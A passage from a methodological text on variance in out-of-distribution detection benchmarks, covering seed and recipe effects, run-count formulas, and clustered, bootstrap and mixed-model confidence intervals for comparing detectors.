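Someone who repeats a comparison could draw new test images, change the training seed, stop training at a different epoch, divide the images into training and test sets differently, use another training recipe or architecture, or choose other datasets. Szyc and colleagues varied most of these one at a time. For ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN as the outliers, the gaps between the highest and lowest AUROC were (in points):

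| What changed | Versions | Nearest neighbours | Maximum softmax probability | Classifier accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier images | 100 | Under 1 | Under 1 | Unchanged |
| Training seed | 10 | 50.0 | 3.3 | Standard deviation about 0.3 |
| Training and test split | 10 | 11.7 | 7.7 | Standard deviation 0.24 |
| ResNet implementation | 3 | 4.7 | 12.8 | 92.9% to 94.5% |
| Augmentation | 6 | 31.5 | 11.7 | 83.6% to 94.8% |

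A gap tends to grow with the number of versions compared, so the rows aren't fully comparable. That strengthens the result in the first row, where even 100 random draws of 10,000 outlier images moved AUROC by less than a point. Across all the detectors and dataset pairs tested, the standard deviation from redrawing was between 0.11 and 0.27 points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so it would be about five times as large with only 400 outliers. The ID images stayed the same in every draw, so these figures leave out part of the error. Still, with test sets of the usual size, the choice of images matters far less than the choice of network.

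The three ResNet implementations were public versions of ResNet-101 or ResNet-110 that differ in details such as kernel sizes and pooling. Maximum logit scored 88.99% on one version and 70.13% on another, and nearest neighbours ranked first on two versions but not on the third. Szyc and colleagues trained each version once, so the gaps between versions include differences between seeds. For softmax, however, the gap is about four times the spread across ten seeds of a ResNet-152, so the implementation probably matters. Describing the network only as "a ResNet" therefore omits a detail that can change the ranking of detectors.

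The table omits the stopping epoch because Szyc and colleagues show it only in graphs. Even after the classifier's accuracy levelled off, AUROC on SVHN fluctuated enough between epochs to change the order of the detectors. It was much steadier with CIFAR-100 as the outliers. Researchers should fix a stopping rule in advance and use the same checkpoint for every detector. Reporting the best of several epochs would be tuning on the test outliers.

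### Which detectors vary most

Szyc and colleagues also repeated training for a MobileNet, a small image network, on CIFAR-100, and for BERT, a language model, on news articles. The MobileNet got ten seeds, with SVHN as the outliers. BERT got eight, with world, sports and business news as the ID classes and science and technology news as the outliers. The table gives mean AUROC in percent and the standard deviation between seeds:

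| Detector | ResNet | MobileNet | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 76.84 ± 14.89 | 65.20 ± 7.63 | 79.21 ± 5.21 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.30 ± 6.29 | 70.52 ± 7.08 | 78.09 ± 2.57 |
| Maximum logit | 84.35 ± 1.51 | 82.47 ± 4.60 | 72.56 ± 7.54 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 85.77 ± 1.09 | 78.11 ± 4.21 | 71.06 ± 11.79 |

On the ResNets, nearest neighbours ranked anywhere from first to last among the seven detectors in the study, depending on the seed. Softmax was always in the top three.

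Szyc and colleagues attribute this to what each detector has to estimate. A classifier only has to separate its classes, and it can reach the same accuracy with many different arrangements of features. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis depend on how each class fills the feature space. In this ResNet that space has about 2,000 dimensions, and there are only 5,000 training images per class, so the estimate could easily change from one training run to the next.

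The explanation fits the ResNets but not BERT, where softmax has the largest spread and Mahalanobis the smallest. BERT's classification accuracy was the most stable of the three, at 97.49% with a standard deviation of 0.11. The spread depends on the combination of detector, network and outliers, not just on whether the detector uses logits or features. With CIFAR-100 instead of SVHN as the outliers, the same ten ResNets gave standard deviations of 7.68 for nearest neighbours and 0.42 for softmax.

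### Three runs that agreed to within a fraction of a point

Zhang and colleagues also tested nearest neighbours on CIFAR-10. Over three training runs, the method's far-OOD AUROC was 92.96% with a standard deviation of 0.14 points, about a hundredth of the spread on the ten ResNets. Yet the accuracy of their classifiers varied as much as that of the ten ResNets, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points.

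Luck is very unlikely to explain such close agreement. If the true standard deviation were 14.89 and the scores followed a normal distribution, three runs would agree this closely about once in 11,000 attempts. Three runs still give only a rough estimate of the spread, since a measured standard deviation of 0.14 is compatible with a true one from 0.07 to 0.88.

Averaging over datasets can't explain much either. The far-OOD score is the mean of four datasets, one of which is SVHN. If the nearest-neighbour score varied by 14.89 points on SVHN and not at all on the other three, the mean would still vary by 14.89/4, or 3.7 points. For the mean to vary by only 0.14, changes on the other three datasets would have to offset the change on SVHN almost exactly each time.

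That leaves the architecture and the training recipe. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs with a gradually falling learning rate and used validation images to choose the checkpoint. Szyc and colleagues mostly used the much deeper ResNet-152 and stopped when the training loss had not improved for ten epochs. A ResNet-18 has 512 features and a ResNet-152 has 2,048, so it should be easier to estimate how the classes are distributed in the ResNet-18's feature space.

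The ten ResNets may also have been poorly trained. In the experiment with random data splits, Szyc and colleagues report an accuracy of 94.41% for the same architecture, compared with 92.73% for the ten seeds, and nearest neighbours scored 86.66% ± 3.13 on SVHN, compared with 76.84% ± 14.89. New splits are unlikely to have raised accuracy that much, since the MobileNet's accuracy was nearly the same in both experiments, so something else about the ResNets' training may have differed. On CIFAR-100 outliers, nearest neighbours averaged 64.27% on the ten seeds and 82.05% on the ten splits, so the features of the ten-seed ResNets seem to have been unsuitable in general, not only for SVHN.

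The training recipe therefore seems the most likely cause, perhaps together with network size, but neither study isolates it. Training both architectures with both recipes, using ten seeds for each combination, would settle the question in 40 runs.

A spread of 50 points is probably unusual for a well-trained image classifier, but some detectors vary by more than 0.14. Zhang and colleagues report far-OOD standard deviations on CIFAR-10 of 0.43 for softmax, 1.36 for Mahalanobis, 3.20 for GRAM and 5.06 for RankFeat. OpenGAN, which trains an additional network, has a mean of 54.61% and a standard deviation of 15.51. When a detector trains its own network, the experimenter has to repeat that training as well as the classifier's.

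### One architecture, 56 training recipes

Changing the seed shows how much a result varies by chance within one training recipe. Krumpl and colleagues studied how results vary between recipes. They collected 56 public ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. One was the original baseline, 22 used different data augmentation, 15 used adversarial training (training on images altered to fool the network), ten used newer recipes designed for high accuracy, seven used contrastive or self-supervised learning, and one kept its spatial filters random. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each network, retuning the hyperparameters every time. They tested on eight outlier sets, grouped as near, far, extreme (digits and clothing) and synthetic.

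They then divided the variance of all these AUROCs among the network, the detector, the outlier category and their interactions. An interaction is the part of a result that two factors produce together, such as a detector doing unusually well on one network.

| Source | Share of variance (%) |
|---|---|
| Outlier category | 34.22 |
| Network × detector | 21.05 |
| Network | 9.69 |
| Network × detector × category | 8.66 |
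| Detector | 7.08 |
| Detector × category | 5.30 |
| Network × category | 3.39 |
| Remainder | 10.62 |

The outlier category accounts for the largest share of the variation, but that 34.22% measures only how category difficulty raises or lowers all detectors' scores together, which doesn't affect their ranking. The category can change the ranking only through its interaction with the detector, which accounts for 5.30%. The interaction between detector and network is four times as large.

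These shares also suggest that a ranking of detectors on one fixed backbone mostly describes that backbone. Averaged over the categories, differences between detectors on a single network combine a part that holds across networks (7.08%) with a part specific to that network (21.05%). The part that holds across networks is about a quarter of the sum (7.08/28.13). If we picked two of the 56 networks at random, the correlation between the detectors' scores on one and their scores on the other would therefore be, roughly, only about 0.25.

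ReAct, which clips unusually high activations before scoring, is a good example of how FPR95 varies between networks when the outliers are iNaturalist plants. MixUp trains on blends of two images, CutMix pastes part of one image into another, and TorchVision 2 is a newer recipe that combines both with other regularisation.

| | Baseline | MixUp | CutMix | TorchVision 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, FPR95 (%) | 16.75 | 40.46 | 58.51 | 88.55 |
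| Maximum logit, FPR95 (%) | 30.62 | 57.70 | 70.93 | 77.52 |
| Classifier accuracy (%) | 76.19 | 77.55 | 78.62 | 80.92 |
| Mean AUROC, 21 detectors and 8 outlier sets (%) | 89.07 | 84.13 | 79.65 | 74.33 |

ReAct has about half the error of maximum logit on the baseline network but does worse on TorchVision 2. Krumpl and colleagues attribute this to changes in the features. In the baseline network, outliers tend to produce irregular activations, and clipping the high ones helps separate them from ID images. The newer recipes compress the features into a smaller range and set far more of them close to zero, so this pattern largely disappears. Nearest neighbours and GRAM, which use distances and feature statistics, depend less on the size of the activations, so their performance drops less.

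Several detectors, including ReAct and ASH, get their best or nearly best results on the baseline network. Their developers probably designed and tested them on that network or one like it. A comparison that uses only the baseline therefore favours these detectors, much as tuning on the test outliers would. SCALE, the best detector on average, has a mean rank of only 5.15 out of 21 across the 56 networks.

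The shares of variance depend on which networks and outliers the study includes. Without the near-OOD datasets, the interaction between network and detector rises to about a third, and without the far-OOD datasets it falls to 16.51%. The strongest forms of adversarial training also produce networks with accuracy below 60%, which few people would deploy as ordinary classifiers. A collection closer to everyday practice might show a smaller interaction.

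The analysis also has only one network per recipe, so it can't separate the effect of the recipe from that of the seed. The 10.62% remainder reflects differences between datasets in the same category, not between repeated runs. Seeds probably account for little of the interaction, though. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet-200 experiments, the standard deviation over three runs was below 1.1 points for every post-hoc detector except OpenGAN and RankFeat, neither of which is among the 21. Those experiments used a smaller network and fewer classes, so they are only a rough guide.

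### Accuracy as a guide to detection

Almost every paper reports classifier accuracy, so it would be a convenient predictor of how well detectors work. Several earlier studies found that more accurate networks are better at OOD detection, but Krumpl and colleagues point out that these studies often also varied the architecture or tested only a few detectors.

With the architecture fixed, they found that detection improves with accuracy up to the baseline's 76% and then gets slightly worse. The rank correlation between accuracy and detection is 0.38 below the baseline and −0.08 above it. Over all networks it is 0.04, which hides both trends. They report very small p-values for these correlations, but the thousands of scores come from only 56 networks, so the true uncertainty is larger than the p-values imply.

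A network's accuracy is an unreliable guide to its mean AUROC. The TorchVision 2 network is the most accurate of the 56, yet its mean AUROC of 74.33% is about the same as the 74.45% of an adversarially trained network with an accuracy of only 56.15%. Two networks from the same family of improved recipes have accuracies of 80.14% and 80.15% but mean AUROCs of 84.65% and 75.69%.

Calibration, or how closely a network's confidence matches its accuracy, doesn't predict detection performance well either. Krumpl and colleagues found a correlation of −0.17 between calibration error and AUROC, and the adversarially trained networks accounted for most of it.

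Readers also can't tell from accuracy whether two papers used equivalent backbones. Szyc and colleagues' ten ResNets would have looked interchangeable in a table of accuracies. To make results comparable, researchers need to share the trained weights, or at least the full training recipe and the seeds.

### Changing the architecture

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier compared 22 detection scores on a convolutional network (VGG-13) and a vision transformer. They used four source datasets and five seeds for each combination of backbone and training method.

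The best types of detector differed between the two kinds of network. For near outliers, energy and maximum logit won most often on VGG-13, but no single family won on the transformer. A comparison on VGG-13 alone would have given little idea of which detector to use with the transformer.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained VGG-13 from scratch but fine-tuned a pretrained transformer, so the difference between the networks could come partly from pretraining rather than architecture. They connect the difference to how tightly each class clusters in the features and how closely the class averages line up with the classifier's weights. The clustering and alignment were both much stronger in VGG-13.

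They also tested whether such measurements can predict, without any outliers, which detectors will do well on a new network. They trained a model on the VGG-13 results and used it to shortlist detectors for ResNet-18. The gap between the best detector on the list and the true best was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap for any fixed choice. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. Detector rankings therefore seem to carry over between similar convolutional networks, but there is no good evidence yet that they carry over further.

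Krumpl and colleagues ran a smaller check with four vision transformers trained only on ImageNet. Like Zhang and colleagues, they found that higher accuracy did not bring better detection, and that detectors which reshape activations did much worse. Nearest neighbours and GRAM performed comparatively well.

### How many seeds a result needs

Suppose we want to know a detector's mean AUROC for one recipe to within h points, with 95% confidence. If s is the standard deviation between seeds, the normal approximation gives the number of training runs as

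$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\, s}{h}\right)^2$$

For softmax on the ten ResNets, s is 1.09, so a margin of one point requires (1.96 × 1.09)² = 4.6 runs, rounded up to 5. For nearest neighbours, s is 14.89, and the same margin requires about 850 runs.

The formula treats s as known, but an estimate from only a few runs is imprecise. Student's t-distribution accounts for this by replacing 1.96 with a larger number, 4.30 for three runs and 2.26 for ten. With this correction, softmax needs 8 runs instead of 5, but a requirement of 850 runs barely changes.

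| Detector and backbone | Spread between seeds | Runs for ±1 point (normal approximation) | Margin with 3 runs | Margin with 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ResNet-152 | 1.09 | 5 | ±2.7 | ±0.8 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet-18 | 1.36 | 8 | ±3.4 | ±1.0 |
| Mahalanobis, ResNet-152 | 6.29 | 152 | ±15.6 | ±4.5 |
| Softmax, BERT | 11.79 | 534 | ±29.3 | ±8.4 |
| Nearest neighbours, ResNet-152 | 14.89 | 852 | ±37.0 | ±10.7 |

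The ResNet-18 row uses the far-OOD average of Zhang and colleagues, and the others use the single-dataset results of Szyc and colleagues.

The figure of 850 is very uncertain. A standard deviation of 14.89 estimated from ten runs is compatible with a true standard deviation between about 10 and 27, which would require between 400 and 2,800 runs. Training that many networks for this purpose is not worthwhile, because a developer usually deploys one network, and the average over 850 would be a poor guide to how well the detector will work on it. If AUROC ranges over 50 points between seeds, that range is the most important result, and it is already clear after ten runs.

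Comparing two detectors requires a slightly different calculation, because what matters is the variation in the gap between them. If both run on the same networks, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and a correlation ρ between their scores, the gap has a standard deviation of

$$s_d = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2}$$

A power analysis then gives the number of runs needed to detect a true gap of δ. For an 80% chance of finding it with a test at the usual 5% level, this is approximately

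$$n = 7.85 \left(\frac{s_d}{\delta}\right)^2$$

On CIFAR-10, the near-OOD results for Mahalanobis and ODIN differed by 1.33 points, with standard deviations of 2.40 and 1.85. Confirming a gap of this size would take about 41 runs if the two detectors' scores were uncorrelated, but about 10 if their correlation were 0.8. Sharing a backbone helps because some seeds are good or bad for both detectors, and this common variation cancels out in the gap.

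But it can't remove variation that affects only one detector. Even if the scores of nearest neighbours and softmax on the ten ResNets were perfectly correlated, the gap between them would have a standard deviation of at least 14.89 − 1.09 = 13.8 points. Measuring that gap to within one point would take more than 700 runs. The published means and standard deviations don't show what the correlation was, so papers should also publish every detector's score on every network.

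A pilot study with three to five seeds is enough to show whether the spread is closer to one point or to ten, but not to measure it precisely. With three runs, the true standard deviation can be anywhere from about half to six times the measured one. With ten runs, it can be about 0.7 to 1.8 times the measured one.

### Why more seeds cannot replace more recipes or datasets

All these run counts apply to one recipe and one set of outliers. A claim that one detector is better in general also has to allow for variation between recipes and between datasets. Suppose we measure the gap between two detectors on D outlier datasets, using R training recipes with S seeds each, and test every network on every dataset. The variance of the average gap is then approximately

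$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\Delta) = \frac{\sigma_D^2}{D} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{RS}$$

Here $\sigma_D$, $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_S$ are the standard deviations of the gap across datasets, across recipes, and across seeds of the same recipe. The square root of the total is the standard error. Adding seeds reduces only the last term. Varying the architecture would add a term like the one for recipes, and a full version would also include interactions, such as a recipe that helps one detector only on certain outliers.

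The table uses invented values of 4 points for datasets, 6 for recipes and 2 for seeds. The last column gives the chance of detecting a true gap of 5 points.

| Datasets | Recipes | Seeds per recipe | Training runs | Variance from datasets | From recipes | From seeds | Standard error | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36 | 1.33 | 6.4 | 12% |
| 4 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 4 | 36 | 0.04 | 6.3 | 12% |
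| 16 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 36 | 1.33 | 6.2 | 13% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 1.33 | 4.2 | 22% |
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 4 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 42% |
| 16 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 61% |

Going from 3 seeds to 100 takes 97 more training runs and barely lowers the standard error, while spreading the original three runs across three different recipes lowers it by a third. With only four datasets, the standard error can never fall below 2 points, however many networks we train.

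For a fixed number of training runs, the best design according to the formula is always to train many recipes with one seed each. But then nobody can tell how much of the variation comes from seeds, as in the study of 56 ResNets. Training two or three seeds for some of the recipes is a reasonable compromise. If results vary between seeds by 15 points instead of 2, the last term dominates, and any additional training run helps a lot.

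Each term belongs in the formula only if the conclusion is meant to apply beyond the cases tested. A company that always trains with one recipe can drop the recipe term and would mainly need to consider seeds and outliers. Someone who recommends a detector to strangers needs all three terms.

The formula also shows why OD-test's roughly 10,000 experiments provide less evidence than one might expect from so many. Scoring the same few networks on more combinations of outliers adds no information about other networks.

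Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe the same problem in machine learning more generally. They found that the data sample, random starting weights and choice of hyperparameters all markedly affect results. An ideal comparison would vary all of these while repeating the whole process many times, including the tuning. They call this prohibitively expensive and say researchers cut corners as a result.

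With post-hoc OOD detectors, most of the computation goes into training the networks, and each trained network can be used to test every detector. Zhang and colleagues did three training runs on their smaller benchmarks but used no repeated runs for their ImageNet-1K results. Krumpl and colleagues used public networks instead of training their own, and ran all 9,408 combinations of network, detector and outlier set on one workstation with two graphics cards. Public collections rarely include several networks trained with the same recipe but different seeds, so a researcher with limited computing power could use public networks to cover many recipes and save the training runs for repeating a few of them.

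## Confidence intervals when experiments share datasets and networks

OD-test reports each detector's average with a 95% error bar based on 308 triplets, which reuse the same few sources, outlier datasets and networks. To interpret the error bar, we need to know which parts of the study are assumed to change if someone repeats it.

### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Papers put three different numbers after a ± sign. The standard deviation s describes how far single results lie from their average. More experiments estimate it better but don't make it smaller. The standard error describes how far the average itself would move if we repeated the whole study. With n independent results it is s/√n. A 95% confidence interval extends the average by a multiple of the standard error on each side:

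$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The multiplier t comes from Student's distribution, as in the earlier calculation of how many runs a result needs.

| Independent runs | Multiplier t | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.71 | 8.98 s |
| 3 | 4.30 | 2.48 s |
| 6 | 2.57 | 1.05 s |
| 10 | 2.26 | 0.72 s |
| 25 | 2.06 | 0.41 s |

With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends about 2.5 standard deviations on either side of the mean. Zhang and colleagues report a near-OOD AUROC of 84.20% for Mahalanobis on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 2.40 points over three runs, so the interval is 78.2% to 90.2%. Mistaking the standard deviation for the interval's half-width would make the result look about 2.5 times as precise as it is. With 25 runs, the same mistake would make a result look less precise than it is.

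Papers can mislabel the number after ±. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) studied medical and industrial images with foreign marks on them, such as ink on a photograph of a skin lesion. Most detectors found a mark more easily when its colour resembled the part of the image that the classifier relies on. For 17 feature-based detectors, the paper gives the average loss of AUROC on dissimilar colours as 7.1 ± 1.8 points and labels 1.8 as the standard deviation. But the 17 losses in its table range from 1.5 to 15.8 points and have a standard deviation of 3.9. The 1.8 is close to the half-width of a 95% interval for the mean. It could also be a slip, since the numbers after ± for the other three groups of detectors do match the standard deviations.

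### The error bars in OD-test

Shafaei and colleagues say how many experiments each bar covers but not how they calculated the bar. In the README for their code, Shafaei, Little and Schmidt (2019) say that they drew the figures with seaborn, a Python plotting library. The code predates seaborn 0.12 by several years. According to seaborn's *Statistical estimation and error bars*, versions before 0.12 could draw only a standard deviation or a bootstrap confidence interval, and a 95% label fits the bootstrap interval.

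To compute a bootstrap interval, the software draws 308 results at random from the 308, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this 1,000 times by default and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages. The bar plot in seaborn 0.9 resamples single rows unless the user names a grouping variable. If Shafaei and colleagues kept that default, their error bars were computed as if every triplet were independent.

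But one unlucky choice can affect many triplets. If tuning on MNIST digits sets the softmax threshold too low for CIFAR-10, as in the earlier example, accuracy can fall on every test dataset paired with that source and those tuning outliers. An unlucky training run of the CIFAR-10 network affects even more results. Results for different sources are also related, because CIFAR-10 serves as outliers when MNIST is the source.

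This makes one of the study's comparisons misleading. Shafaei and colleagues plot the older two-dataset experiment, with 46 results per detector, beside OD-test, with 308. For the same spread, the formula makes the OD-test bar 2.6 times shorter, yet both averages depend on the same 46 pairs of source and tuning outliers. The bars for single sources have the same problem on a smaller scale, because the roughly 50 triplets behind each bar come from one source and at most eight outlier datasets.

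### Two intervals for one average

Suppose a detector's 308 accuracies have a standard deviation of 0.15, and its six source averages have a standard deviation of 0.10. (Both values are invented.) We can calculate two intervals:

| What we treat as independent | Calculation | Half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 308 triplets | 1.96 × 0.15 / √308 | ±0.017 |
| 6 source averages | 2.571 × 0.10 / √6 | ±0.105 |

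The second interval is six times as wide. Its standard error is 0.041, which is what 13 or 14 independent triplets with a spread of 0.15 would give. The small number of sources also raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.571.

The narrow interval would be right if each triplet used a newly drawn source, outlier dataset and network. The wide interval is for predicting the average over new sources, such as satellite images and X-rays instead of digits and small photographs. It doesn't account for new outlier datasets, because all six sources were tested against nearly the same ones.

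It also assumes that the six sources are roughly a random sample of possible sources, but researchers chose them because they were familiar and available. No formula can correct for that, so even the wide interval applies to new sources only if they resemble these six.

A wide interval can be the wrong choice, though. Suppose a factory has exactly six cameras and a fixed list of things that could appear in front of them by mistake. If it tests every combination, there are no other datasets to generalise to, so differences in difficulty between cameras add no uncertainty. A narrow interval is then appropriate, because the only remaining uncertainty comes from the test images and the training runs.

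The factory could calculate that interval directly by retraining all its networks with five seeds and averaging over every combination for each seed. If the five averages had a standard deviation of 0.006, the interval would be ±0.007. The ±0.017 above would be too wide because it includes the differences between cameras as error.

OD-test's main finding probably holds under either choice. An interval of ±10.5 percentage points around BinClass's 68% accuracy would end below 79%, far short of the near-perfect accuracy on familiar outliers. The ranking of detectors with similar averages is much less certain.

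### Comparing two detectors on the same experiments

Most of the spread in those averages has nothing to do with the detector. Digits are easier than photographs for nearly every method, so the intervals for two detectors will be wide and will overlap even if one beats the other on every source. These accuracies are also invented:

| Source | Detector A | Detector B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
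| MNIST | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.04 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.01 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| STL-10 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.767 | 0.737 | 0.030 |
| Standard deviation | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.014 |

The separate intervals are 0.767 ± 0.104 and 0.737 ± 0.108, which overlap almost completely. A paired comparison subtracts first and then calculates the interval from the six differences:

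$$0.030 \pm 2.571 \times \frac{0.014}{\sqrt{6}} = 0.030 \pm 0.015$$

This interval excludes zero. The difficulty of each source affects both detectors, so subtracting their scores mostly removes it. If we treated the two columns as unrelated samples, the interval for the difference would be about ±0.13.

OD-test suits this because each detector ran on the same experiments and Shafaei and colleagues published the raw results. Overlap between the bars in their figures is a poor test of which detectors differ.

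Pairing narrows the interval only if the two detectors tend to do well on the same datasets or networks, and it can otherwise widen it. Krumpl and colleagues ranked 21 detectors on each of their 56 networks. SCALE, which rescales activations before scoring, had a mean rank of 5.15, with a 95% interval of 4.08 to 6.22. GRAM had a mean rank of 6.54, with an interval of 5.84 to 7.24. The widths imply that the standard deviation of rank across networks is about 4.0 for SCALE and 2.6 for GRAM, so SCALE ranks better on average but less consistently.

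The gap between them is 1.39 ranks. Its interval depends on a correlation that the two separate intervals don't reveal:

| Correlation between the two ranks | Gap and 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.39 ± 0.94 |
| 0 | 1.39 ± 1.28 |
| −0.5 | 1.39 ± 1.54 |

The ranks of SCALE and GRAM are plausibly negatively correlated across networks, because training recipes that compress the features tend to hurt detectors like SCALE more than GRAM, and when one detector drops in a ranking, others must rise. The only way to determine whether SCALE reliably outranks GRAM is therefore to subtract their ranks on each of the 56 networks.

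### When results share both networks and datasets

Subtraction leaves the differences themselves dependent, since several can come from the same network or the same outlier dataset. Suppose we train six networks with different recipes, test A and B on six outlier datasets, and record A's AUROC minus B's, in points. The values are invented:

| Network | Data 1 | Data 2 | Data 3 | Data 4 | Data 5 | Data 6 | Mean |
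|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 9 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −5 | −4 | −2 |
| Mean | 6 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

The 36 differences average 3 points with a standard deviation of 4.01, so treating them as independent gives 3.0 ± 1.4. But A does well on nearly everything with network 1 and badly on nearly everything with network 6.

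A clustered standard error allows for this. We choose a group, here the network, and subtract the overall mean from every difference. We then add up the deviations within each group before squaring. With N differences $d_{gi}$ in G groups,

$$SE^2 = \frac{G}{G-1} \cdot \frac{1}{N^2} \sum_{g=1}^{G} \Big( \sum_{i \in g} (d_{gi} - \bar{d}) \Big)^2$$

Deviations within a network largely cancel in the inner sum if the results are unrelated, but if they all have the same sign, they add up and make the standard error large. The deviations add up to 30 for network 1 and −30 for network 6. The standard error is 1.41 instead of 0.67, and with the multiplier for six groups the interval is 3.0 ± 3.6.

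When all groups are the same size, the formula is equivalent to averaging within each network and using the six averages. It is more useful when group sizes differ, as in OD-test, where some sources have fewer triplets. Either way, the multiplier should depend on the number of groups, not the number of results. Grouping by outlier dataset instead of by network gives 3.0 ± 2.5.

Each of these intervals covers one kind of change. A claim about new networks and new datasets needs both at once, and the groups cross, since every network meets every dataset. One way to handle crossed groups is the pigeonhole bootstrap, which Owen (2007) described in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*:

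1. Draw six networks at random from the six, allowing repeats.
2. Separately draw six outlier datasets in the same way.
3. Average the differences for every drawn network on every drawn dataset. If network 1 came up twice and dataset 3 came up three times, their shared result counts six times.
4. Repeat thousands of times and look at the spread of the averages.

Resampling whole rows and columns, rather than the 36 cells one at a time, keeps related results together. Owen showed that resampling cells individually can be seriously misleading for crossed data, and cited McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap is exact for such data.

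In this example the standard deviation of the resampled averages is 1.57, so 1.96 standard errors give ±3.1. This is narrower than the interval for new networks alone because a bootstrap with six units slightly underestimates the variance and doesn't apply the larger multiplier needed for six units. Resampling whole groups accounts for the dependence but doesn't make up for having few groups. Seaborn's "units" option, which runs a multilevel bootstrap using a grouping variable, has the same limitation. With the six sources as units, it would give the earlier average an error bar of about ±0.07, which is much better than ±0.017 but still narrower than ±0.105.

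A mixed model estimates how much each factor contributes. It describes the difference on network i and dataset j as

$$d_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + e_{ij}$$

where μ is the average difference across all networks and datasets like these, $a_i$ is the effect of the network, $b_j$ is the effect of the dataset and $e_{ij}$ is whatever remains. The model treats the effects as random draws and estimates their variances. Here these are 11.76 for networks, 5.36 for datasets and 1.44 for the remainder, so

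$$SE^2 = \frac{11.76}{6} + \frac{5.36}{6} + \frac{1.44}{36} = 2.89$$

This has the same form as the variance formula for planning a study, but uses estimates from the data. The standard error is 1.70. With a multiplier of about 2.28, which allows for the small numbers of both networks and datasets, the interval is 3.0 ± 3.9.

A mixed model can handle missing combinations and further factors, such as the outliers used for tuning in OD-test. It can also separate variation between recipes from variation between seeds if some recipes have several runs. But its variance estimates are very rough when a factor has few units, such as three or four networks. Averaging within networks is often the better choice for a small study, because readers can check it by hand.

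### A tiny p-value from 56 networks

Ignoring shared networks can also produce tiny p-values, like those that Krumpl and colleagues report for classifier accuracy and AUROC. Their overall rank correlation of 0.04 has a p-value far below 0.001. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no relationship. For a correlation of 0.04 it depends almost entirely on the number of observations:

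| What counts as one observation | Number | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| A network | 56 | 0.77 |
| A network and detector | 1,176 | 0.17 |
| A network, detector and outlier dataset | 9,408 | 0.0001 |

Only the last row fits the reported value, so the test very probably counted each network 168 times, although each has only one accuracy.

The correlation of −0.08 among networks at or above the baseline accuracy has the same problem. A correlation that small would need about 570 independent networks to reach the usual 5% significance level, ten times as many as the whole study has. The correlation of 0.38 among networks below the baseline would need only about 27. The initial rise in detection with accuracy therefore has much better support than the later decline.

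This arithmetic is only a rough check, because the correlation between accuracy and each network's average AUROC may differ from 0.04. A permutation test would be more direct. It shuffles the 56 accuracies among the networks, keeps each network's 168 scores together, and counts how often the shuffled correlation is at least as strong as the real one. The correction weakens the claim that detection gets worse as accuracy rises further, but not the advice against using accuracy as a guide to detection.

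### Rank tests

Rank tests use only the order of the results, as mean ranks do. In *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, Demšar (2006) recommended them for machine learning, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to compare two methods and the Friedman test to compare more.

The Wilcoxon test ranks the paired differences by size, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the negative ones. The six network averages above are 8, 5, 4, 2, 1 and −2. The two differences of size 2 share ranks 2 and 3, so each gets 2.5. Only one difference is negative, so the negative total is 2.5. If A and B were equally good, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Of the 64 possible combinations of signs, four have a negative total of 2.5 or less, and another four are as extreme in the other direction. The p-value is therefore 8/64, or 0.125.

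The simpler sign test counts only wins and losses. A wins on five of six networks, which gives p = 0.22. If we wrongly treated all 36 cells as independent, A would have 25 wins, 7 losses and 4 ties, and p would be 0.002. Using ranks doesn't remove the dependence between cells.

Both tests have a smallest possible p-value. With five networks, it is 2/32, or 0.0625, when all five differences have the same sign, so five networks can never reach the 5% level however large the differences are. Six can reach 0.031. Lee and Kang report this value in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* for their comparison of sorted and unsorted class distances, where the unsorted version inflated more on all six CIFAR-100 architectures. Across all 11 ImageNet networks, p was 0.001.

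Lee and Kang trained each CIFAR-100 architecture with three seeds and rightly counted six architectures rather than 18 networks. Their tests still treat the outlier datasets as fixed, since every network was tested on the same five or six. The 11 public ImageNet networks include closely related models, such as two versions of ResNet-50, so 11 probably overstates the number of independent units somewhat.

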